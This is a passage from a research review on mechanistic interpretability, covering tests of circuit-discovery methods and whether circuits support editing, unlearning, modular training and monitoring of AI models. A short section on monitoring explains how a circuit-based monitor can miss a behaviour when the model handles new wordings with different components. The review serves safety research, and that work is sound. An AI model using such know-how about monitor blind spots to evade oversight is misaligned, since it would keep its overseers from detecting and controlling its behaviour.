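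Yavuz's data fit this explanation. When the right answer led by less than 4 logits, 13 of the 15 flipped questions had disjoint subsets, compared with 4 of 13 when it led by more. Yavuz calls this analysis exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results, and the more confident answers also belonged to different questions.

The study is small, with models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and only one random control group per question. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token and selected neurons largely by their individual effects, so the 12 neurons could exclude some that matter only in combination. Rounding errors in the two-step experiments reached half a logit in one model. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by comparing logits, without checking what the model would write. The four-neuron subsets that did make Qwen write "Simba" all shared the same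 two neurons.

Yavuz suggests that anyone who presents a group of neurons should report the effect of values from other inputs, the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer, and the model's initial confidence. These are easy to measure. Without them, an 18-neuron group that changes an answer shows only that intervening on those neurons is enough to change it.

### Formal tests for circuits

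Shi and colleagues developed a set of hypothesis tests based on random comparisons. These include the three strict tests that the IOI circuit failed: equivalence (the circuit performs like the full model), independence (the rest of the model retains nothing relevant to the task) and minimality (every edge is needed). To decide whether an edge is needed, they add a random, presumably useless path to the circuit and compare the effect of removing the real edge with that of removing an edge from the path.

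In toy transformers, a circuit for repeating earlier sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for predicting a later year in GPT-2 small failed all three tests, as did the IOI circuit.

A circuit passes these tests when they detect no problem, so passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so the failures are better evidence than the passes.

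Shi and colleagues also designed two looser tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones made of paths from the input to the output. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This suggests that its faithfulness isn't luck, but it isn't very good evidence that the circuit is right. If a behaviour needs 20 particular edges, and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it will keep all 20 only 12% of the time. Any circuit that includes those 20 edges could therefore beat most of the random ones, even if half of its other edges were useless. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

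Their other loose test removes the circuit from the model. For all four circuits from trained models, this did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, this no longer held for the documentation circuit. When removal meant replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This is possible because replacing every activation gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some mixes two prompts and can push the output further from the original. The effect disappeared when activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

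Minimality is also hard to define. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four versions of increasing strength. In one of the weaker versions, removing any single component breaks the circuit. But two components might cancel each other out, so that removing either one ruins the answer and removing both changes nothing. Yavuz's minimality check originally removed one neuron at a time, and Yavuz later corrected it for this reason. A stronger version requires that removing any set of components breaks the circuit. The strongest requires the smallest possible circuit, which the previous version doesn't guarantee.

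No version of minimality can distinguish between two parts that do the same job, but an intervention can show that the model uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model whose parts A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and whose output is 1 if either part is 1. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts gets every such prediction right. In a language model, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the candidate circuits, because a backup part may be active only in some contexts.

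Circuit explanations also assume that an effect measured in one patching experiment stays about the same when other parts of the model change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that patching one place at a time generally can't show this. The researchers tested the assumption on the connection between the IOI heads that steer attention away from "John" and a Name Mover Head. With the Name Mover Head's output fixed, the connection's effect changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size across the states they tested. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met their criteria in all eight sentence templates. But their comparison with control heads was inconclusive, so the effects of heads unrelated to IOI might be just as stable. Partly for this reason, they treat the result as exploratory.

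The verdict on a circuit can depend on the type of ablation, so the software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of a single score.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results for neural networks and proposes a general remedy, which is to run the same method on *B* randomised versions of the network and calculate

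$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can be fairly cheap.

The paper applies it to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes at the same layer in 100 randomised networks. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers did significantly better than those in the randomised networks. The words themselves already carry much of this information, and random layers preserve it.

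The same test is harder to apply to circuits. A randomised GPT-2 can't do IOI, so the full model scores about the same as the empty circuit, and the usual formula for faithfulness divides by the difference between those scores, which is close to zero. The paper lists milder alternatives, such as randomising one block of the network, using a checkpoint from early in training, or shuffling the labels, but it doesn't report trying them on circuits. It cites Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive searches of tiny networks, which also found explanations for random networks.

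For methods that train a mask, an experimenter could also reward the circuit for choosing the wrong name. If training produced an equally small and accurate circuit for the wrong name, finding one for the right name would reveal little about how the model normally answers.

Learned features have had more such testing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge where the latent was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions worked about as well for the random version as for the trained one. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the descriptions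 then did little better than chance. This suggests that the random models' latents do track something real, namely which tokens are in the text.

The trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their latents responded to. In later layers, this range was wider in trained models, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores also differed more between trained and random models when the models were smaller. Heap and colleagues' result therefore casts doubt on the scores, but SAEs may still find genuine computation in trained models.

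Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead held some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

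### Shuffled weights

The same idea has an older use in the search for modules. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated the weights of small image classifiers as a network and divided the neurons into 12 groups. They scored each division by how much of each group's total weight led outside it:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{weight between group } i \text{ and the rest}}{\text{total degree of group } i}$$

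A lower n-cut means more separate groups. Training usually lowered it, but an uneven distribution of weights can also do that by chance. The researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, searched each shuffled network for groups, and compared its n-cut with the trained network's. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights and changes only which neurons they connect. The search has to be repeated on each shuffled network because a good search can find well-separated groups even in random networks.

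Simple networks were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffles if training included dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, or pruning, which removes weak weights. A medium-sized image model usually wasn't, except with certain combinations of these techniques. Large models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), shows how much the choice of null model matters. Pruning sets many weights to zero. Shuffling only the remaining weights preserves the pattern of connections, and networks shuffled this way were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so part of the structure came from which connections survived pruning. The trained networks were more clusterable than both, so the sizes of the remaining weights also contributed.

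Clusterability depends only on the weights, so it can't establish that a group has a function. Filan and colleagues did find a hint of a connection between the two. They trained networks on pairs of side-by-side images, some to name the digit that both images showed and others to give the last digit of the sum. The sum requires a network to process each image separately, and the networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, though not in absolute terms.

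### Planted circuits

Researchers can test a circuit-discovery method by building a model with a known circuit. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program determines which heads and MLP blocks do each step. But these models are unrealistic, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

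Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, use compiled models as templates for more realistic ones. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new transformer and train it with two kinds of intervention:

1. They patch a step's value from another input into both models, and penalise the new model if its output differs from the template's.
2. They patch a component outside the planted circuit, and penalise any change in the output.

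When they left out the second penalty, components outside the circuit also affected the answer. When they included it, they could train the main models until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation example. The collection has 86 models, each with one task. One of these tasks is a simplified version of IOI.

Gupta and colleagues compared discovery methods on 16 of the models using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. ACDC scored highest, though not significantly higher than EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because gradients in these models are very small. ACDC also clearly outperformed a method that trains a mask over nodes (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons based on hand-found circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two.

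*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* uses planted circuits as training data. The researchers trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, to recognise circuit edges in some models and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a mask-training method adapted to each model separately.

These scores are less useful than they sound for listing a circuit's edges. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, of which 20 belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, a circuit edge ranks, on average, below about 49 edges that don't belong, so most of the top 20 could be wrong. The graph network may also have learned to recognize planted circuits rather than circuits in general. The researchers limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

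A more basic objection is that the planted mechanism may not be the only one in the model. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence for this. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero changed the output. They suggest that the planted circuits may not fully explain the models' behavior, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

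This may be because the second penalty in their training method applies only when a component's effect changes from one input to another. Components outside the circuit can therefore still supply a constant that the model needs, as Yavuz's 12 neurons do. Whether such a component belongs to the circuit depends on whether the circuit is meant to include everything the model needs or only the components whose effect varies with the input. So even a planted circuit is the correct answer only for a particular kind of ablation.

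Gupta and colleagues argue that their small models are still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on them won't work on a large language model. EAP may be an exception, since its failure may have come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. It also did well on IOI in the MIB benchmark, although MIB measures faithfulness rather than correctness. Success on the small models is limited evidence too, because each model has only one task, so they can't be used to test whether a method confuses the circuits of different tasks. Makou and colleagues partly address this limitation with small transformers that have two rules.

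Tests with planted features have given worse results. Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, though the artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations.

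### An order for the tests

Testing the search before any circuit it returns makes sense, because later results are hard to interpret if the search finds circuits in noise. The controls that are easiest to run should come next. From the fourth step onwards, the experimenter should use new prompts, because a circuit will usually look better on the prompts used to select it.

| Step | Artifact it rules out |
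|---|---|
| 1. Write down the behaviour, prompts, unit, ablation, metric and rule for the circuit's size, and plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices | A result that depends on settings chosen after seeing the data |
| 2. Run the search on planted circuits, including a model with two mechanisms | A search that misses known mechanisms or merges them |
| 3. Run the whole search on at least 20 randomised versions of the network or data | A circuit found in noise |
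| 4. Compare the circuit with random ones matched for size, layers, component types and use | An effect that any similar set of parts would have |
| 5. Replace the circuit's activations with values from other inputs of the same kind | A constant signal mistaken for information about the input |
| 6. Score the circuit separately on different groups of prompts | An average that hides several mechanisms |
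| 7. Repeat the search with new samples and seeds, look for disjoint alternatives, and test subsets | One of many solutions presented as the only one |
| 8. Change parts of the circuit in the intact model and check whether the circuit predicts the new output | A circuit that works only in isolation or leaves out a backup |
| 9. Remove the circuit from the intact model and measure this task and others | General-purpose parts mistaken for a module |

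Step 7 can cover every subset only when the group of parts is small. Twenty parts have more than a million subsets, so for most circuits the experimenter will have to sample them, and a sample can miss a rare alternative. Steps 3 and 8 need the most new work, because there is no standard way to randomise a language model while keeping the behaviour under study, and no general rule for choosing the interventions that would expose a backup.

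## Whether circuits support targeted safety interventions

A developer who has found the circuit behind a dangerous skill could try to remove the skill, edit it, or monitor the circuit to see when the model uses it. Each use requires the circuit to have different properties, and each can fail because of a different artifact of the discovery method.

| Use | What it requires | What can defeat it |
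|---|---|---|
| Removing a behaviour | No other part of the model can produce the behaviour | An alternative circuit, such as a backup |
| Editing a behaviour | The circuit is specific, so changing it leaves other behaviours alone | Several mechanisms merged into one circuit, or parts that many tasks share |
| Monitoring a behaviour | The same parts carry the behaviour on new inputs | A circuit that changes with the wording or the sample |

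Removal usually requires specificity too, since deleting the whole model would remove any skill. Faithfulness doesn't measure any of these properties.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Early research on model editing assumed that the best place to change a fact is wherever the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

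They located the facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the clean activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered.

Next they made the model give a false answer using ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. If the assumption were right, edits should work best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. But at layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

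Tracing predicts editing success poorly partly because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. ROME's success also counts against the assumption that facts should be edited where tracing locates them, because tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers normally edit. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, the tracing results did predict success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following them.

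An edit can add a new answer without deleting the old one, as long as it writes something stronger before the model produces its output. The result therefore leaves open whether location matters more for removing knowledge than for adding it.

### Unlearning in selected parts of a model

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Some methods update only the parts of the model that seem to hold that knowledge. To test whether this helps, researchers have to compare it with updating an equally large random set of parts and with updating the whole model.

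Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, made both comparisons in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In their main experiment, they trained each model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport, and used two methods to choose which parts of the model to train. One method, output tracing, selects parts that affect the answer, and includes causal tracing and attribution patching. The other selects the MLP layers that look up the fact. To find these layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

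Training the parts selected by output tracing was often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. Training the lookup layers worked better. On multiple-choice questions, which the researchers had not used for the edit, the resulting models gave the new sport more often than models edited using the other selections, by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers when causal tracing had guided the edit, but only about 20% when the edit was in the lookup layers.

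This is probably because output tracing tends to pick out the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer. Changing those parts can stop the model from answering one kind of question but leave the fact available for another. After such edits, probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most selections did about equally well. On a set of more general facts, edits to the lookup layers carried over better to rephrased questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts, but the relearning test showed no clear difference between the methods. These results support working out what each part does, but they are less encouraging for circuits from ACDC or EAP, which select parts by their effect on the output.

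Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no benefit from localisation. They taught two models 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of the question-answer pairs. Three localisation methods each selected 10% of the models' value vectors (the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream). The methods scored 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama 3.1 8B on the trade-off between forgetting and retention (higher is better), compared with 0.529 for a random 10%. In OLMo 2 7B they scored 0.508 to 0.542, compared with 0.582 for a random selection.

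The methods may have selected the wrong neurons, so the researchers tested unlearning on facts whose location they knew. They taught a model these facts by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors, then tried to remove them by updating either the same vectors or a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, updating the same vectors gave no significant advantage (all *p* > 0.3). With one common method in Llama, updating the same vectors scored 0.619 and updating different ones scored 0.625. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the average gap on this measure was never more than 0.018.

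This is possible because the neurons in a layer add their outputs together, so changing some neurons can cancel the outputs of others. When Lee and colleagues trained each selection of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, the wrong vectors did so about as well as the right ones.

Cancelling knowledge may be less durable than deleting it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained the personal details of fictional people into known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Then they tried to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

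Existing unlearning methods barely targeted the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three methods, SimNPO, had an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method given the true locations reached 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well, but it leaked more of them after the researchers trained the models further on other people's details. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO leaked no more than the method given the locations. The two methods also had different training objectives, so Boglioni and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly than the experiment with value vectors did.

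The two experiments with planted knowledge suggest that where one intervenes matters little for suppressing an answer but sometimes matters for keeping it suppressed. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also reports that researchers could accurately locate the knowledge they had planted, but that its location did not predict the better place to intervene, which depended on the unlearning objective and the kind of data.

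It is not clear that newer localisation tools make targeted interventions more effective. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four of them on small models and harmless facts. One tool broke some of Qwen3-1.7B's MLP layers into smaller components. Deleting the components for particular film directors lowered accuracy on the targeted facts from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it began to damage facts about other films. This was clearly more specific than deleting random components in one run, but only slightly more specific in another. RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the target text without first locating the knowledge, lowered accuracy by about 0.70, though Proud and Fram did not check the damage to other facts at that point.

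The researchers used another tool to remove features related to Harry Potter or the Republic of Ireland from Gemma 2 2B. The edited models resisted relearning better than comparable models edited with RMU, but so did several models from which the researchers had removed random features. The resistance may therefore come from how the tool edits the weights, whichever features it targets. In a third experiment, on a model with 67 million parameters, weak edits left the target facts intact, and stronger ones damaged the model's recall of other facts or its performance on general text. The search sometimes selected identical components for different facts, which makes it impossible to edit one of those facts alone.

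### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best example of a successful repair is in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every example right by detecting gender instead of profession.

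The repair had four steps:

1. Find a circuit of sparse autoencoder features that explains the classifier's accuracy on the training data. It contained 67 features.
2. Look at the text that activates each feature most strongly and the tokens that the feature affects. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
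4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group on which the classifier was least accurate.

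| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Given only each biography's similarity to chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
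| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features nearly eliminated gender's influence on the classifier, and retraining brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the labels that the repair was designed not to need.

The original circuit combined cues for profession and gender, and 82% of its features were irrelevant to the intended task, so it was far from being a module for recognising professions. The repair worked because the features were narrow enough for a person to tell the two kinds of cue apart. The circuit had to include most of the features through which gender affected the answer, but it didn't have to be unique.

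Neurons were much less useful. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron-based version of the repair because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's activations, including residual stream coordinates, so this doesn't directly contradict the later evidence that many MLP neurons are interpretable. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, removing a few features from the circuit destroyed performance, whereas they had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

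This was an easy case in some respects, because the model was small, there were only two professions, and gender is a cue people readily recognise. The classifier performed only one task, so the repair did not have to preserve any other ability. Removing a skill from a general-purpose model is harder, because other skills may depend on the same features.

### Monitoring a circuit on new inputs

There is less direct evidence about monitoring. A monitor could track a circuit's components and flag activity that matches a known pattern. If the model handles a new wording with different components, the monitor could miss the behaviour despite a perfect record on familiar prompts. GPT-2's separate circuits for the two name orders in IOI suggest that this can happen.

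But circuits with different edges can do the same job, as Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common words did. The stability of a circuit's edges is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will work. Developers would need to test the monitor on wordings not used to design it, including prompts where the behaviour is absent.

A model's circuits can also change when developers train it further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits made mainly of MLP blocks tend to stay in the same components during later training. It suggests that this stability may explain why some researchers have found localised unlearning much better than random selection for knowledge such as biology. It contrasts such knowledge with a copying task that depends mainly on attention heads. A monitor attached to attention heads might therefore need more frequent checks.

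### Training removable parts into a model

Proud and Fram suggest that separating a capability during training may be easier than finding it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced one way to do this. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing masks the gradients so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network. Developers can then delete that region, which removes much of what those examples taught.

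Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only these reserved parts. They switched the reserved parts off for articles labelled as other subjects, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on articles with uncertain labels updated the whole model.

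The method tolerates some labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the parts already reserved for Spanish. The researchers call this self-reinforcing localisation. Ordinary data filtering lacks this protection, because any Spanish text the filter misses can update the whole model.

With its biology parts deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to regain the performance of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. By this test, deleting the parts reserved for biology was about as thorough as never teaching the subject. The method also slowed general learning by 6%.

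Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into GRAM, which adds several small modules beside the main MLP in each layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the added modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP always stays on. Text about a special subject updates that subject's module every time and the shared parts only some of the time. Updating the shared parts more often improves performance on the subject but makes it harder to remove.

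The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, with separate modules for four topics. They report performance as a compute ratio, where 0.94 means the model does as well as an ordinary one did after 94% of its training. GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it kept. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both.

Removing a module left performance on its topic well above zero. With the module for deadline stories off, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories, close to the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen any. Most of what a model needs for them is ordinary English, which it can learn from other stories. The right comparison for removal is therefore a model that never learned the topic.

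The researchers also tested more realistic data, building modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp into an 800-million-parameter model. The results were again close to those of filtering, for both the removed subjects and the kept ones. After further training on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, the model recovered about as little of it as filtered models did, and much less than models that had unlearned the subject after training. Results stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM also produced five combinations of capabilities in one training run, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

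These modules nearly meet the full definition of a module, because switching off the part for one subject does little damage to the rest of the model. But they exist because Roland and colleagues chose the subjects and labelled the data in advance. The method provides no module for a capability that nobody anticipated, and its success isn't evidence that ordinary models contain similar parts.

Two later methods start from an existing model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes unwanted behaviour into a removable adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. It extends the approach to 8-billion-parameter models in reinforcement learning and 32-billion-parameter models in supervised fine-tuning. The method isolates what the model learns during the new training, but any unwanted behaviour already in the frozen weights would remain.

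*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move existing hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous text trains only these experts. General text trains only the original experts, with the removable ones switched off. The method relies on the original experts losing their hazardous knowledge as they learn to work without the removable ones. The attention layers and other shared parts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them would remain.

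Modules can be hard to find even in networks trained to be modular. When Soligo and colleagues penalised long connections in small navigation networks, the standard Louvain algorithm wrongly split the modules. The researchers had to modify it to account for the network's layers and which neurons were active together. Stronger penalties produced more separate modules but moderately reduced the networks' success at the task.

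### Training with fewer connections

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each part has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. The circuits were sufficient to do the tasks alone. They were also necessary, since removing their few nodes from the intact model severely reduced performance. Many circuits in ordinary models don't meet both conditions.

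Necessity still doesn't establish specificity, but a small circuit makes specificity easier to check, because there are fewer nodes to follow through the model.

The sparse models that yield these smaller circuits are less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, which was not true of ordinary models, but it describes sparse models as retaining only some language modelling ability. Comparisons of sparse and ordinary models at a similar loss also don't account for the extra size or training that a sparse model may need to reach that loss.

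The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing ordinary model. If the bridges are accurate, researchers could study a mechanism in the sparse model and then intervene in the ordinary one. They would still have to measure the side effects in the ordinary model, because the corresponding parts may also have other functions there.

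### Whether good effects are enough

On the pragmatic view of explanations, an intervention doesn't need a unique circuit, as long as it removes the unwanted behaviour and leaves everything else intact. The profession classifier supports this view, and so does ROME's success at changing answers by editing layers where tracing did not find the fact. Steering also supports it. Adding a chosen direction to the model's activations can make a behaviour more or less likely whether or not the components that read that direction form a module, though the side effects still need testing.

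The opposing argument is that an intervention's effects on known inputs don't justify trusting it on new ones. Suppose an intervention works on all of 300 randomly chosen test prompts. The developer can then be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of prompts from the same source, but the calculation doesn't cover other languages, longer conversations or prompts written in another style. The athlete results show that the concern is realistic, because most edits that changed the answer to the original question did not change it when the question was multiple choice. SimNPO also looked almost as good as the method that used the known location of the email addresses, but further training brought back more of the addresses after SimNPO than after the other method.

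Finding a circuit doesn't solve this problem by itself, since the circuit is also based on known inputs. It helps if researchers can use the circuit to predict correctly what will happen on new ones. Guo and colleagues predicted that edits to the lookup layers would survive a change of format better than edits to the parts that produce the answer, and the prediction was correct. The comparison with equally large random selections makes it unlikely that the size of the edit was responsible. This result is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, even if edits elsewhere could also work.

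The pragmatic view is therefore right to judge interventions by their effects, but the tests have to include new kinds of input, relearning and damage to other skills. How thorough they need to be depends on the consequences of failure. A balanced set of biographies may be enough to test the profession classifier. But if the edit is meant to remove a dangerous skill, one surviving route to that skill could be enough to cause harm, so the edited model should also be compared with one that never learned it.
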